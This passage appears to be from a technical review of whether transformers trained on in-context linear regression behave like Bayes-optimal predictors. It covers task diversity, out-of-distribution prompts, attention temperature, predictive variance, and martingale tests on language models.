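- Evidence from training grows as N^(1−α), more slowly than the number of prompts. Under Bayes' rule it would grow in proportion to N.
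- The weights on the two predictors are the same for every prompt. A Bayesian who was unsure which predictor to trust would also learn from the prompt itself, and would shift to ridge regression if no listed task fitted the examples.

Wurgaft and colleagues tested their formula only on prompts from the training tasks, where the second difference matters least.

They also dispute that models above the threshold only get closer to ridge regression during training. In a simpler task, where a model predicts draws from an urn, the model kept moving slowly towards memorisation even with a long list of urns. The time it took to get halfway between the two predictors grew faster than the number of urns, so a threshold could appear only because training stops too early. However, the last two switches came later than the formula predicted, and the regression models described above showed no sign of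 a switch.

Although they use different terms, the two sides agree that above the threshold, the trained transformer is close to optimal for the Gaussian the tasks were drawn from, but not for the tasks it trained on. They disagree about whether a preference for simple solutions counts as a prior and whether enough training would overcome it.

### Tasks from part of a sphere

Training tasks can also be limited in range instead of number. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) drew unit-length task vectors from a spherical cap, the set of all directions within an angle φ of a fixed axis. They trained ten-layer GPT-2-style transformers on ten-dimensional tasks, with up to 50 pairs per prompt, and tested them on tasks at all angles from the axis.

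Models trained on small caps did well only on tasks from the cap. On those tasks, they were more accurate than least squares when prompts were short, as one would expect from a model with a strong and correct prior. When φ was about 120° or more, the error was low on the whole sphere, including directions almost opposite the axis. Label noise of variance 0.25 raised this threshold to about 135°. The threshold was the same for models with two, three and ten layers, and for tasks in different numbers of dimensions, down to three. The number of independent directions can't explain the threshold, because even a small cap contains d of them.

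The Bayes predictor for the cap would fail on these tests. For a task at 175° and a cap of 120°, the nearest task in the cap is 55° away, which gives an error of about 0.85 in long prompts with very little noise, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. Goddard and colleagues conclude, much as Raventós and colleagues had argued, that the transformer generalises because it does not match the Bayes predictor for its training tasks.

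The result is less surprising than the angle suggests, because a 120° cap covers 94% of the sphere in ten dimensions. Knowing that a task lies inside the cap provides less than a tenth of a bit of information, so learning where the cap ends would do little to reduce the training loss. But coverage alone does not determine the threshold, since the same cap covers only 75% of the sphere in three dimensions. The long lists of tasks are a stronger test than the cap, because the model could have reduced its training loss substantially by memorising them.

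Goddard and colleagues also varied both kinds of diversity together, training 480 models on 4 to 2,048 tasks drawn from caps of different sizes. Models trained on few tasks failed on new tasks even inside the cap. Models trained on many tasks succeeded only inside the cap when it was small, but across the whole sphere when it was large. With more training tasks, models could succeed on the far side of the sphere after training on a somewhat smaller cap.

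## Prompts unlike those seen in training

Ridge regression is a fixed formula that works on any set of numbers. If a transformer computes it, its predictions should also match the formula on kinds of prompts that weren't in training. Agreement on ordinary prompts can't show that the transformer computes ridge regression, because any model with a low enough training loss will agree with the formula on those prompts.

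A model can fail this test and still be Bayes-optimal for its training distribution, because a Bayes predictor for one prior doesn't have to do well on tasks from another. The discrete-prior estimator on unlisted tasks is one example. As another example, suppose the coefficients in training always lie between −1 and 1. A noiseless prompt with a coefficient of 5 is then impossible under the prior, so Bayes' rule doesn't define a prediction for it.

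The objection is weaker when only the inputs change. The posterior over task vectors depends on the inputs in the prompt, but not on the distribution they came from. With a Gaussian prior and noiseless labels, the posterior mean is the minimum-norm least-squares solution for any inputs, however large or skewed. A failure on unusual inputs is therefore evidence that the model does not apply Bayes' rule to every prompt, whereas a failure on unusual tasks may be evidence only that it does not run least squares. A model could fail in either way and still be near-optimal on training prompts.

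### Altered prompts in 20 dimensions

Goddard and colleagues note that a transformer's success on new prompts may depend on the type of shift, and the experiments by Garg and colleagues support this. They took their transformer, trained on noiseless Gaussian prompts, and multiplied either the task vector or all the inputs, including the query, by a constant. Least squares has no error in any of these cases. The transformer had the following errors with 40 examples:

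| Factor | Task vector rescaled | Inputs rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.0012 | 0.30 |
| 1/2 | 0.0008 | 0.013 |
| 1 (no change) | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 0.0016 | 0.043 |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.58 |

Tripling the inputs and tripling the task vector both triple the labels, so large labels can't explain the difference between the columns. Plausibly, the model works iteratively, with step sizes suited to inputs of variance 1. In gradient descent, scaling the labels scales the prediction by the same factor. But tripling the inputs multiplies their variance by nine, which makes a fixed step far too large, and dividing them by three makes each step nine times less effective. Garg and colleagues did not test this explanation. Larger models were not consistently better on rescaled inputs, and the results varied between training runs even in ten dimensions.

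The transformer also departed from least squares on skewed inputs. Garg and colleagues gave the inputs variances proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on down to 1/400, along random directions. The transformer matched least squares for the first ten examples, and then its error levelled off. The ten weakest directions account for only 3% of the label variance, so the model probably learned the rule along the strong directions and never recovered the weak ones. Larger models did have lower errors on these inputs. The theory of deep linear attention likewise predicts that a model trained on a single input covariance Σ will do poorly on a new one.

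Other changes did little harm:

- **Inputs from a random ten-dimensional subspace.** The error was 0.036 after 10 examples and 0.0014 after 20. XᵀX has no inverse in this case, so the model can't depend on ordinary matrix inversion.
- **Examples in one orthant.** Each input coordinate kept the same sign in all the examples, but not in the query. The error with 40 examples was 0.004, about seven times the usual value but still small. These inputs share a large mean, which makes one eigenvalue of their second-moment matrix 36 times the others, so the model tolerates some imbalance.
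- **A query orthogonal to every example.** The prompt then contains no information about the label, and the model predicted a value close to zero, as minimum-norm least squares does.
- **A rescaled query.** Doubling the query alone, or dividing it by up to 16, barely raised the error.

The model and least squares share an error peak on noisy labels. This peak is better evidence for the formula than another accurate prediction would be, because least squares does badly there. However, *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) reports that prompts altered to force a wrong prediction transfer poorly between transformers and least squares, which suggests that their algorithms differ.

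### Directions missing from training

Garg and colleagues trained their model on inputs in every direction. *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead analyses one layer of exact softmax attention trained on only K distinct inputs, which are perpendicular unit vectors that appear equally often in the prompt. The head can therefore predict by finding examples with the same input as the query and copying their label. The test prompts use K other perpendicular vectors.

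Their formula for the scores amounts to a key-query matrix proportional to

VVᵀ − v̄v̄ᵀ,

where the columns of V are the training inputs and v̄ is the unit vector along their sum. If the new inputs are perpendicular to all the old ones, every score is zero. The head then returns the plain average of the labels, and its error is 1 − 1/K times that of always predicting zero.

The head can fail even when the new inputs span the same space as the old ones. The weights respond only to differences among the training inputs, and v̄ is what those inputs have in common, so a query along v̄ scores zero with every example. Least squares would be exact in both cases.

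### Labels and inputs outside the training range

*Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (Naim, Bolte and Asher, 2025) sets a stricter standard, distribution-independent in-context learning, which requires accurate predictions for every function in a class, every query, and every set of examples that determines the function. Least squares meets this standard for linear functions.

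They trained 12-layer softmax transformers on noiseless polynomials of degree 1 to 6 in one variable, with inputs and coefficients drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. They then widened the range of the coefficients. The results for straight lines were:

| Coefficient range | Squared error | Relative to always predicting zero | Exact regression, cut off at ±2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 0.000009 | 0.00002 | 0 |
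| ±2 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| ±3 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| ±5 | 4.29 | 0.37 | 3.47 |
| ±10 | 27.1 | 0.65 | 26.0 |

Least squares has no error in any row, and higher degrees gave a similar pattern. Naim, Bolte and Asher call this pattern a "cliff-shaped collapse". The error rises more than 4,000-fold between the first two rows, but its ratio to the error of always predicting zero climbs gradually and stays below 1.

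The last column, calculated for comparison and not taken from their paper, gives the squared error of a perfect regression method whose predictions are capped at ±2, because no training label is larger than 2 in size. Such a limit would account for most of the transformer's error, although we can't tell from average errors whether the model works this way. It fits a conjecture from Naim and colleagues' 2024 study of linear functions, that a model stores the largest and smallest values from training as limits on its output. It may also explain why Garg and colleagues' model still predicted well when the task vector was tripled, since Gaussian training has no sharp upper limit and occasionally includes labels three times the typical size.

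Widening the training range of inputs and coefficients to ±5 reduced the error in the ±10 test from 27 to 1.6 but raised the error in the ±1 test from 0.000009 to 0.01. A model trained on the range ±100 had large errors even within that range.

Testing a model on coefficients outside the training range shows only whether it runs least squares, because the training prior rules those coefficients out. The errors Naim, Bolte and Asher found with new inputs are harder to reconcile with Bayesian prediction. They trained one model on inputs between 0 and 1 and tested it on inputs between −1 and 0, which are no larger in magnitude, and the error still rose sharply. Two noiseless examples determine a line, so a predictor that applied Bayes' rule to any inputs would have made no error.

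In a ten-dimensional experiment, the functions were random neural networks with one hidden layer and no bias terms. On ordinary prompts, the transformer's error was 0.23 times the error of always predicting zero. This ratio rose to 0.79 when the labels were ten times as large, and to 0.77 when the inputs were only three times as large. Tripling every input to such a network triples every label, so a method that adjusted to the scale of the data would have kept the ratio at 0.23.

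### Is softmax attention to blame?

Naim, Bolte and Asher blame two parts of the architecture. One is the final layer normalisation, which comes just before the model reads out its prediction. With 256 coordinates, the normalised vector has length at most 16 before a learned rescaling and shift. A linear readout of the result therefore has a maximum that doesn't depend on the prompt.

Attention can also concentrate on too few tokens. Drawing queries from nine times the training range, with the examples unchanged, reduced the effective number of tokens in the first layer's averages to about 1.8.

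Naim, Bolte and Asher found that, for very large queries, predictions for polynomials settled at the same values whatever the examples in the prompt. A softmax head returns a weighted average, which can't exceed the largest value in it, but this simpler explanation doesn't seem to explain the finding because the bound depends on the labels in the prompt. If the scores depend only on the inputs, multiplying every label by ten leaves the attention weights unchanged and multiplies the output by ten. Nadaraya–Watson regression, which averages labels in this way, had about 5% of the error of always predicting zero when the coefficients were within ±1, and 6% when they were within ±10.

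Their asymptotic analysis better explains what happens with large queries. It covers one layer of exact softmax attention without normalisation, in which every input and label is a separate number, embedded in the same way. The score between the query x and a token t is then c·x·t, where c is set by the weights. If c is positive and x is large, the query gives nearly all its attention to itself, and the output is close to x times a fixed vector. If c is negative, nearly all the attention goes to the most extreme token in the prompt, and the output stays bounded. In both cases, the slope of the output for large x comes from the weights rather than from the examples, as regression requires it to.

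This does not explain the failure on larger coefficients, where the queries stay within the training range. The best evidence on that failure comes from models that Naim, Bolte and Asher retrained with different components:

| Model | Squared error, coefficients ±1 | Squared error, coefficients ±10 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard softmax transformer | 0.000009 | 27 |
| No final normalisation | 0.000004 | 36 |
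| Softmax at a changed temperature | 0.000007 | 30 |
| Linear attention | 0.000009 | 30 |
| No attention, no final normalisation | 0.00007 | 42 |
| Transformer with a built-in ridge step | 0.0007 | 0.08 |

The fifth model averages encoded examples and passes the result through a feed-forward network. It fails without either of the suspected components, so neither is necessary for the failure. The linear-attention result is also evidence against a claim in *SSA* (Naim, Bhar and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper with overlapping authors, that softmax is a "primary cause" of generalisation failures under distribution shift. The simplest explanation for the failure on larger coefficients is that training does not determine what a flexible network does with labels larger than 2.

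Only the last model passes the test. Its transformer receives the inputs but not the labels, and an exact ridge calculation then fits the labels, so its predictions are proportional to the labels by design.

### Correcting the attention temperature

Some of the damage from rescaled inputs or noisier labels is repairable without retraining. The attention temperature T is a number that divides the scores before the softmax, so a higher temperature spreads attention more evenly. Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift*, derive the best value for a single layer. They replace softmax with its first-order approximation for small scores,

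aᵢ ≈ (1/L)(1 + (sᵢ − s̄)/T),

where s̄ is the average score. Their assumptions make the plain average of the labels negligible, so if the layer predicts u at temperature 1, it predicts u/T at temperature T. For a noise-free target t, the expected squared error is

E[t²] − 2E[tu]/T + E[u²]/T².

At a low temperature the last term dominates because the predictions are too large. At a high temperature the predictions shrink to zero and the error returns to E[t²]. If E[tu] is positive, the best value in between is

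T = E[u²]/E[tu].

Now suppose the weights suit inputs of variance 1, but the test inputs have variance v in every direction. With prior variance τ² for the task vector, the best temperature is approximately

T = v + (vd + σ²/τ²)/L.

In long prompts, the best temperature T is the new input variance. Noise raises it only in short prompts. When v and τ² are both 1, 1/T is almost exactly the best learning rate from the one-step theorem, L/(L + d + 1 + σ²). In this linearised model, 1/T therefore acts as a step size.

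Even when test prompts follow the training distribution, the best temperature isn't 1. It is about 1.5 with 50 inputs, 100 examples and little noise. Demir and Doğan set the weights by hand to imitate ridge regression, using an average of XᵀX over the training prompts in place of each prompt's own matrix. Part of the improvement from adjusting the temperature therefore comes from correcting for this approximation rather than for the distribution shift.

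A single temperature can correct the size of the coefficients but not their direction. With very long prompts, if the input variance rises from 1 to 3 in every direction, the layer's predictions are three times too large, and a temperature of 3 corrects them completely. If the inputs have two directions and the variance rises to 3 in only one of them, the best temperature is 2.8. On a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1, it lowers the error from 3.0 to 0.11, and longer prompts can't remove the remaining error.

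For noise, Demir and Doğan report that the best temperature closes the gap to the Bayes predictor in simulations with as many examples as dimensions. The calculation below, for 50 examples and 50 dimensions with τ² = 1, suggests that this is true only when noise dominates:

| Noise variance | Error at T = 1 | Error at the best T | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.02 | 0.51 | about 0.015 |
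| 100 | 3.02 | 0.75 | 0.73 |

The temperature formula and these simulations rely on the linearised softmax. With exact softmax, if a head scores examples by xᵢ·x_q, multiplying all inputs by √3 multiplies every score by 3, and setting T = 3 restores the original attention weights exactly. Without noise, the labels also grow by a factor of √3, and so does the prediction, as it should. This argument covers a single layer, whereas in a deep transformer the scores in later layers can also depend on the labels.

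Demir and Doğan gave Garg and colleagues' trained model, a full softmax transformer, inputs with covariance 3I. Its error no longer fell steadily as the prompt grew. Correcting the temperature reduced this irregularity and improved the predictions. They also tested the language model Llama-2-7B on science questions whose in-context examples included wrong answers. Adjusting the temperature improved its accuracy, and the best temperature rose with the share of wrong answers. They chose the temperature with a rule of thumb based on the mean and variance of the scores, and describe this part of the work as preliminary.

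Naim, Bolte and Asher also raised the temperature of their trained transformers, but this did not fix predictions for larger coefficients. Demir and Doğan's formula gives a reason to expect this result. The prior variance τ² appears only in the noise term, so with noiseless labels, larger coefficients do not change the best temperature.

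## Whether the full predictive distribution is Bayesian

The comparisons so far concern only the predicted label, and squared error tests only how close that label is to the posterior mean. A Bayesian learner also has a distribution over the possible labels, which is wider where the examples carry little information and changes coherently as data arrive. A model could match ridge regression on every prompt without any measure of its own uncertainty. Most models in the earlier sections have no such measure, because they output only one number.

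### Predictive variance

With a Gaussian prior of variance τ² and noise of variance σ², the posterior covariance of the task vector is

S = (XᵀX/σ² + I/τ²)⁻¹.

The label of a query x_q then has a Gaussian distribution. Its mean is the ridge prediction, and its variance is

σ² + x_qᵀ S x_q.

The first term is label noise, which more examples cannot reduce. The second is the remaining uncertainty about the task. It depends on the inputs in the prompt but not on their labels, and it grows with the square of the query vector's norm.

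In the worked example from the first section, with examples (1, 1.2) and (2, 1.8) and σ² = 0.5, the posterior variance of w is 0.091. This gives:

| Query | Prediction | Predictive variance | 95% interval | Coverage if one counts only the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.59 | −0.63 to 2.38 | 93% |
| 4 | 3.49 | 1.95 | 0.75 to 6.23 | 68% |

The last column describes a predictor that has the correct mean but leaves out uncertainty about w. Its squared error is optimal, but when the query is 4, its "95%" intervals miss the label about a third of the time.

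A model needs a different training loss to learn the whole distribution. One such loss is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual label. The exact posterior predictive distribution minimises its expected value. For continuous labels, the usual method is to divide the range into bins and predict a probability for each. Prior-data fitted networks are transformers trained this way on synthetic datasets from a chosen prior. The best known is TabPFN, which makes predictions for tables of data.

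### How attention could compute the variance

Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, prove that attention layers can compute the mean and the variance together. Their proof relies on the fact that regression can also give the variance. If we replace each example's label with xᵢ·x_q, its similarity to the query, and τ² = 1, then the ridge regression prediction at the query is the amount by which the examples reduce the variance. For the query 1 in the worked example, the new labels are 1 and 2, and ridge regression predicts 5/5.5 = 0.909. The predictive variance is 1 + 0.5 − 0.909 = 0.591, as before.

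In the first layer of the construction, every example attends to the query and stores its similarity. Each later layer takes one step of an iterative solver on the real and the artificial labels at once, and a small feed-forward network converts the resulting mean and variance into bin probabilities. With k layers and B bins, the total variation distance from the exact distribution, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event, is at most of order

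e^(−(1−ρ)k) + 1/B,

plus the error of the feed-forward network and the probability of a label outside the bins. The number ρ is below 1 and depends on the prompt's inputs.

This result covers finite prompts and the full distribution. Like the ridge construction by Bai and colleagues, though, it shows only that suitable weights exist, and it does not use softmax attention. The attention scores are unnormalised inner products or Gaussian similarities, exp(−|x − x′|²/2). The construction also needs the examples to attend to the query, which they cannot do in GPT-style models because the query comes last.

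Normalisation helps on longer prompts, as it does in single layers. Kang and colleagues prove that the largest stable step size of their solver is inversely proportional to the number of examples, so a solver with weights tuned to short prompts can diverge on long ones. Dividing by the sum of the scores removes this problem when the similarities are Gaussian. Longer prompts still need more layers, because the solver converges more slowly on them.

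The experiments used models that keep the sparse structure of the construction but learn its weights. In linear regression with five inputs and 128 to 512 examples, the distance from the exact distribution fell as the number of layers rose from 2 to 32 and the number of bins from 16 to 256. It fell roughly as a power of the depth, slower than the exponential rate in the theorem. In nonlinear regression with eight inputs, models were trained on 64 to 128 examples and tested on 40 to 200. Outside the training range, the unnormalised model's error rose sharply, while the normalised model's error stayed stable. With 16 inputs, predictions and 90% intervals improved with depth and with longer training prompts.

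### Recovering the posterior by sampling

A model can make good point predictions from a wrong posterior. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) gives an example with two coefficients and the single observation x = (1, 1), y = 1. Under a Gaussian prior, the posterior has a single peak at (0.5, 0.5). Under a prior that favours coefficients of zero, most of the posterior probability lies near (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the mean is the same. For the query (1, −1), both posteriors give a mean prediction of 0, but under the second one the label is probably near 1 or −1.

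Even the distribution of the next observation may not reveal the posterior. Someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias and someone who has seen 1,000 evenly split flips both forecast heads with probability 50%. After one more head, the first forecast rises to 67% and the second barely moves. The difference shows up only over several observations, so Aswadi and colleagues let the model generate them:

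1. Start with a prompt, draw a random new input, and sample its label from the model's predictive distribution.
2. Add the new pair to the prompt and repeat.
3. Fit least squares to the completed sequence, which gives one sampled task vector.

Many repetitions give a sample from the model's implied posterior, or from its implied prior if the prompt is empty. If the model were exactly Bayesian, each infinitely long sequence would settle on one task vector, drawn from the posterior.

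They applied this to two-layer softmax transformers with eight inputs, noise variance 0.25 and 256 output bins. Each prompt had eight examples, and the model added 56 more. Least squares on 64 pairs has a standard error of about 0.07 per coefficient, so the method blurs the posterior slightly.

With eight training tasks, the implied prior was concentrated near those tasks. The implied posterior closely matched the exact one for the discrete prior on a prompt from a familiar task, but on a prompt from an unfamiliar task it matched neither this posterior nor the Gaussian one. Aswadi and colleagues can't tell whether the model departs from both or the sampling method fails on such prompts, because the method is valid only if the model's successive predictions are consistent with one another.

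As the number of training tasks grew, the implied posterior shifted towards the Gaussian prior, just as the point predictions did. In another task, the model predicts draws from an urn with 12 possible outcomes. After 16 draws, the implied posterior showed the shift but the predictions did not.

Unfamiliar data do not always produce such a mismatch. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained small transformers on random sequences, with new hidden parameters for each sequence, and compared them with the exact Bayes predictor for the training prior. In one test they scrambled the token labels, which put the sequences outside the training family. The Bayes predictor's loss was then 2.299 bits per token higher than that of a predictor that knew the parameters, and the transformer's was 2.309 higher. The transformer therefore closely matched the Bayes predictor's loss even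 on data where that predictor did badly. This result probably differs from the regression result because these models trained on a continuous range of sources instead of eight fixed tasks.

### Language models on number pairs

Language models also output probabilities, but no one trained them specifically for regression. Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024), in *From Words to Numbers*, gave 12 of them 50 noiseless examples as text, with lines such as "Feature 1: 0.52" and "Output: 31.4", and asked for the next output. They averaged over 100 random datasets. In one task, only one of three inputs mattered, and the labels were typically about 40 in size:

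| Method | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.12 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.14 |
| GPT-4 | 2.26 |
| Gradient boosting | 2.58 |
| Random forest | 5.32 |

Linear regression would have been exact, but Vacareanu and colleagues rounded the inputs to two decimals, which alone causes an error of about 0.12. Claude 3 Opus ranked third of 31 methods, behind linear regression with and without polynomial features and ahead of ridge regression. Beating ridge regression is not evidence against Bayesian prediction, because the ridge baseline used a default penalty instead of the correct one, which alone would give it an error of about 0.8 here.

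Results on real data are more mixed. *Large Language Models as Universal Predictors?*, a 2025 study of small tables, reports that most language models did worse than the classical methods on regression, and that on one dataset most did worse than plain linear regression. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Variable names provide priors*, tested five newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on 20 scientific datasets. With five examples, the models' median R², the share of variance explained, was 0.35, compared with −0.08 for the best three supervised methods. With 100 examples, the two groups performed about equally. When Ma and colleagues removed the variable names, the language models fell behind TabPFN from 25 examples onwards. Much of the language models' advantage on small samples therefore comes from knowledge about the variables, which ridge regression on the numbers alone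 does not have.

The number of inputs may also matter, though the evidence here comes from classification rather than regression. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) reports that a language model's accuracy fell as random projections spread the same data over more columns, while the accuracy of classical methods stayed the same or improved.

*In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen-3 models of 8 to 32 billion parameters with the Bayes predictor on noisy labels. The functions had one to four inputs and were drawn from known Gaussian-process priors, and the models saw up to 49 examples. The models' errors generally approached those of the Bayes predictor and stayed well below those of a nearest-neighbour rule.

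The comparison is not very demanding, because label noise limits how far any predictor can improve on always predicting zero. With the variances that Akata and colleagues state, always predicting zero would give a mean absolute error of 0.036, and knowing the function exactly would reduce it only to 0.025. The nearest-neighbour rule cannot do better than 0.036, because it copies the noise in the neighbour's label. The models' predictions also fitted priors over rough functions better than priors over smooth ones, but some of this difference disappeared after Akata and colleagues corrected for the wider distributions that rough priors imply.

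### The martingale test

Testing a model for coherence does not require knowing its prior. In the worked example, the posterior mean of w is 0.873. Suppose the Bayes predictor samples its own label y for a new input of 1 and treats the pair as data. The posterior mean becomes (4.8 + y)/6.5. Since y averages 0.873, the new posterior mean also averages 5.673/6.5 = 0.873. Self-generated data contain no new information, so conditioning on them cannot make a Bayesian's forecasts drift on average. A sequence with this property is called a martingale.

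The property holds for the whole distribution. The predictive variance at the query 1 is 0.591. After one sampled pair it falls to 0.577, but the mean now varies across samples with variance 0.014, so the total is still 0.591. Least squares with a fixed noise variance is overconfident, but a test of the mean alone would miss this because its estimate stays at 0.96 on average. The overconfidence shows up in its total variance, which rises from 0.5 to 0.514.

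In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) ran such tests on Llama 2, Mistral 7B and several GPT models up to GPT-4. Their data were coin flips, numbers from a Gaussian distribution, and short texts about whether patients had a symptom and a disease. They sampled continuations from each model and compared the drift with that of a reference Bayesian model.

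After 50 coin flips, most models passed when the continuation was 25 flips long, although GPT-4 did not. Failures were more frequent when the continuation was 100 flips long. On 100 Gaussian numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were tested on the patient texts, and both deviated. Falck and colleagues also measured how uncertainty about the coin's bias shrinks with more data. For Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, it shrank more slowly than it would under Bayes' rule, while GPT-3 and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian rate.

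Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in language models is not Bayesian. This is right for exact Bayesian inference, but failures on long continuations are weak evidence against approximate inference because, as they point out, small errors accumulate. A 1% chance of a serious deviation at each step becomes a 63% chance of at least one over 100 steps. They therefore emphasise the short continuations, where the Gaussian results are the strongest evidence. None of the tests used numerical regression pairs.

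The test is also strict enough to reject models trained to be Bayesian. According to Aswadi and colleagues' survey of later work, Nagler and Rügamer found in 2025 that TabPFN fails it. Ng and colleagues found that TabPFN violates even a weaker condition, yet posteriors sampled from it gave intervals with nearly the right coverage, so an incoherent model can still be fairly well calibrated.

In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that language models are not exactly Bayesian and measure how much this increases their log loss. For data from the Bayesian model, the extra loss at each step equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the exact predictive distribution and the language model's. After 256 coin flips, this divergence was only 0.020 bits for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 bits for Qwen2.5-14B.

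They also tested linear regression, where the match was much looser than for coin flips. They gave the models pairs of numbers and compared the models' next-digit probabilities with the exact ones. With one input, the divergence for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.39 bits at 25 examples to 0.13 at 100. With two inputs, it was still 0.32 bits at 100 examples.

With shorter prompts, the models were closer to the Bayes predictor than to least squares with a fixed noise variance. For Qwen2.5-7B with four examples, the divergence was 0.77 bits from the Bayes predictor and 1.43 bits from least squares. The models' variance also correlated with the Bayesian variance across queries, at 0.57 to 0.83 depending on the model and setting.

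This comparison favours the Bayesian reading because the alternative ignores all uncertainty about the coefficients. A standard frequentist prediction interval includes that uncertainty. In the worked example, the variance used for that interval at a query of 1 would be 0.600, almost the same as the Bayesian 0.591. The result is good evidence that the models widen their predictions when data are scarce, but it does not show that they combine a prior with the data.

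Chlon and colleagues trace the models' sensitivity to the order of examples to positional encoding, the signal that marks each token's position. Small transformers trained without it gave the same prediction for every order. However, a model that ignores order can still drift. The two-head softmax layer trained by He and colleagues also ignores order, but it always shrinks its coefficients. If the layer is treated as a gradient step of fixed size 0.887, its estimated coefficients would shrink by about 7% on average while it extends a 40-example prompt with 40 samples of its own.

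### From small regression models to language models

When a model is trained only on regression prompts, the posterior predictive distribution minimizes the training loss, and the experimenter knows the prior. Neither is true of a model trained on ordinary text. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents*, a 2025 critique, accepts the martingale results and argues that Bayesian prediction depends on the training environment and is not inherent in transformers. The experiments with few training tasks support this, since the same architecture behaved like different estimators after different training. We therefore can't use success on synthetic regression, which shows what transformers can learn, to predict what a language model has learned from text.

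The unknown prior also makes language models harder to test. Ma and colleagues built tasks from physical formulas in which two inputs had equal values in every example, so that only their names indicated their roles. The models' predictions followed the names, and swapping the names reversed the predicted relation. As they added examples that contradicted the names, the predictions shifted towards the examples, and in four of the five models this shift was consistent with Bayesian updating. A language model whose predictions differ from those of ridge regression may therefore be using a different prior, one that changes with the wording of the prompt.

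Evidence about the internal computation in language models is also limited. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) reports that probes can estimate the quantiles of a model's next-number distribution from its hidden states in time-series tasks. This shows that the hidden states contain information about the model's uncertainty, but not that the uncertainty is correct. Chlon and colleagues copied a small part of the hidden state from one coin-flip prompt into another with different counts, and the prediction moved most of the way to that of the first prompt. Copying random parts had almost no effect. They also ran this intervention on a lookup task, but not on regression pairs.
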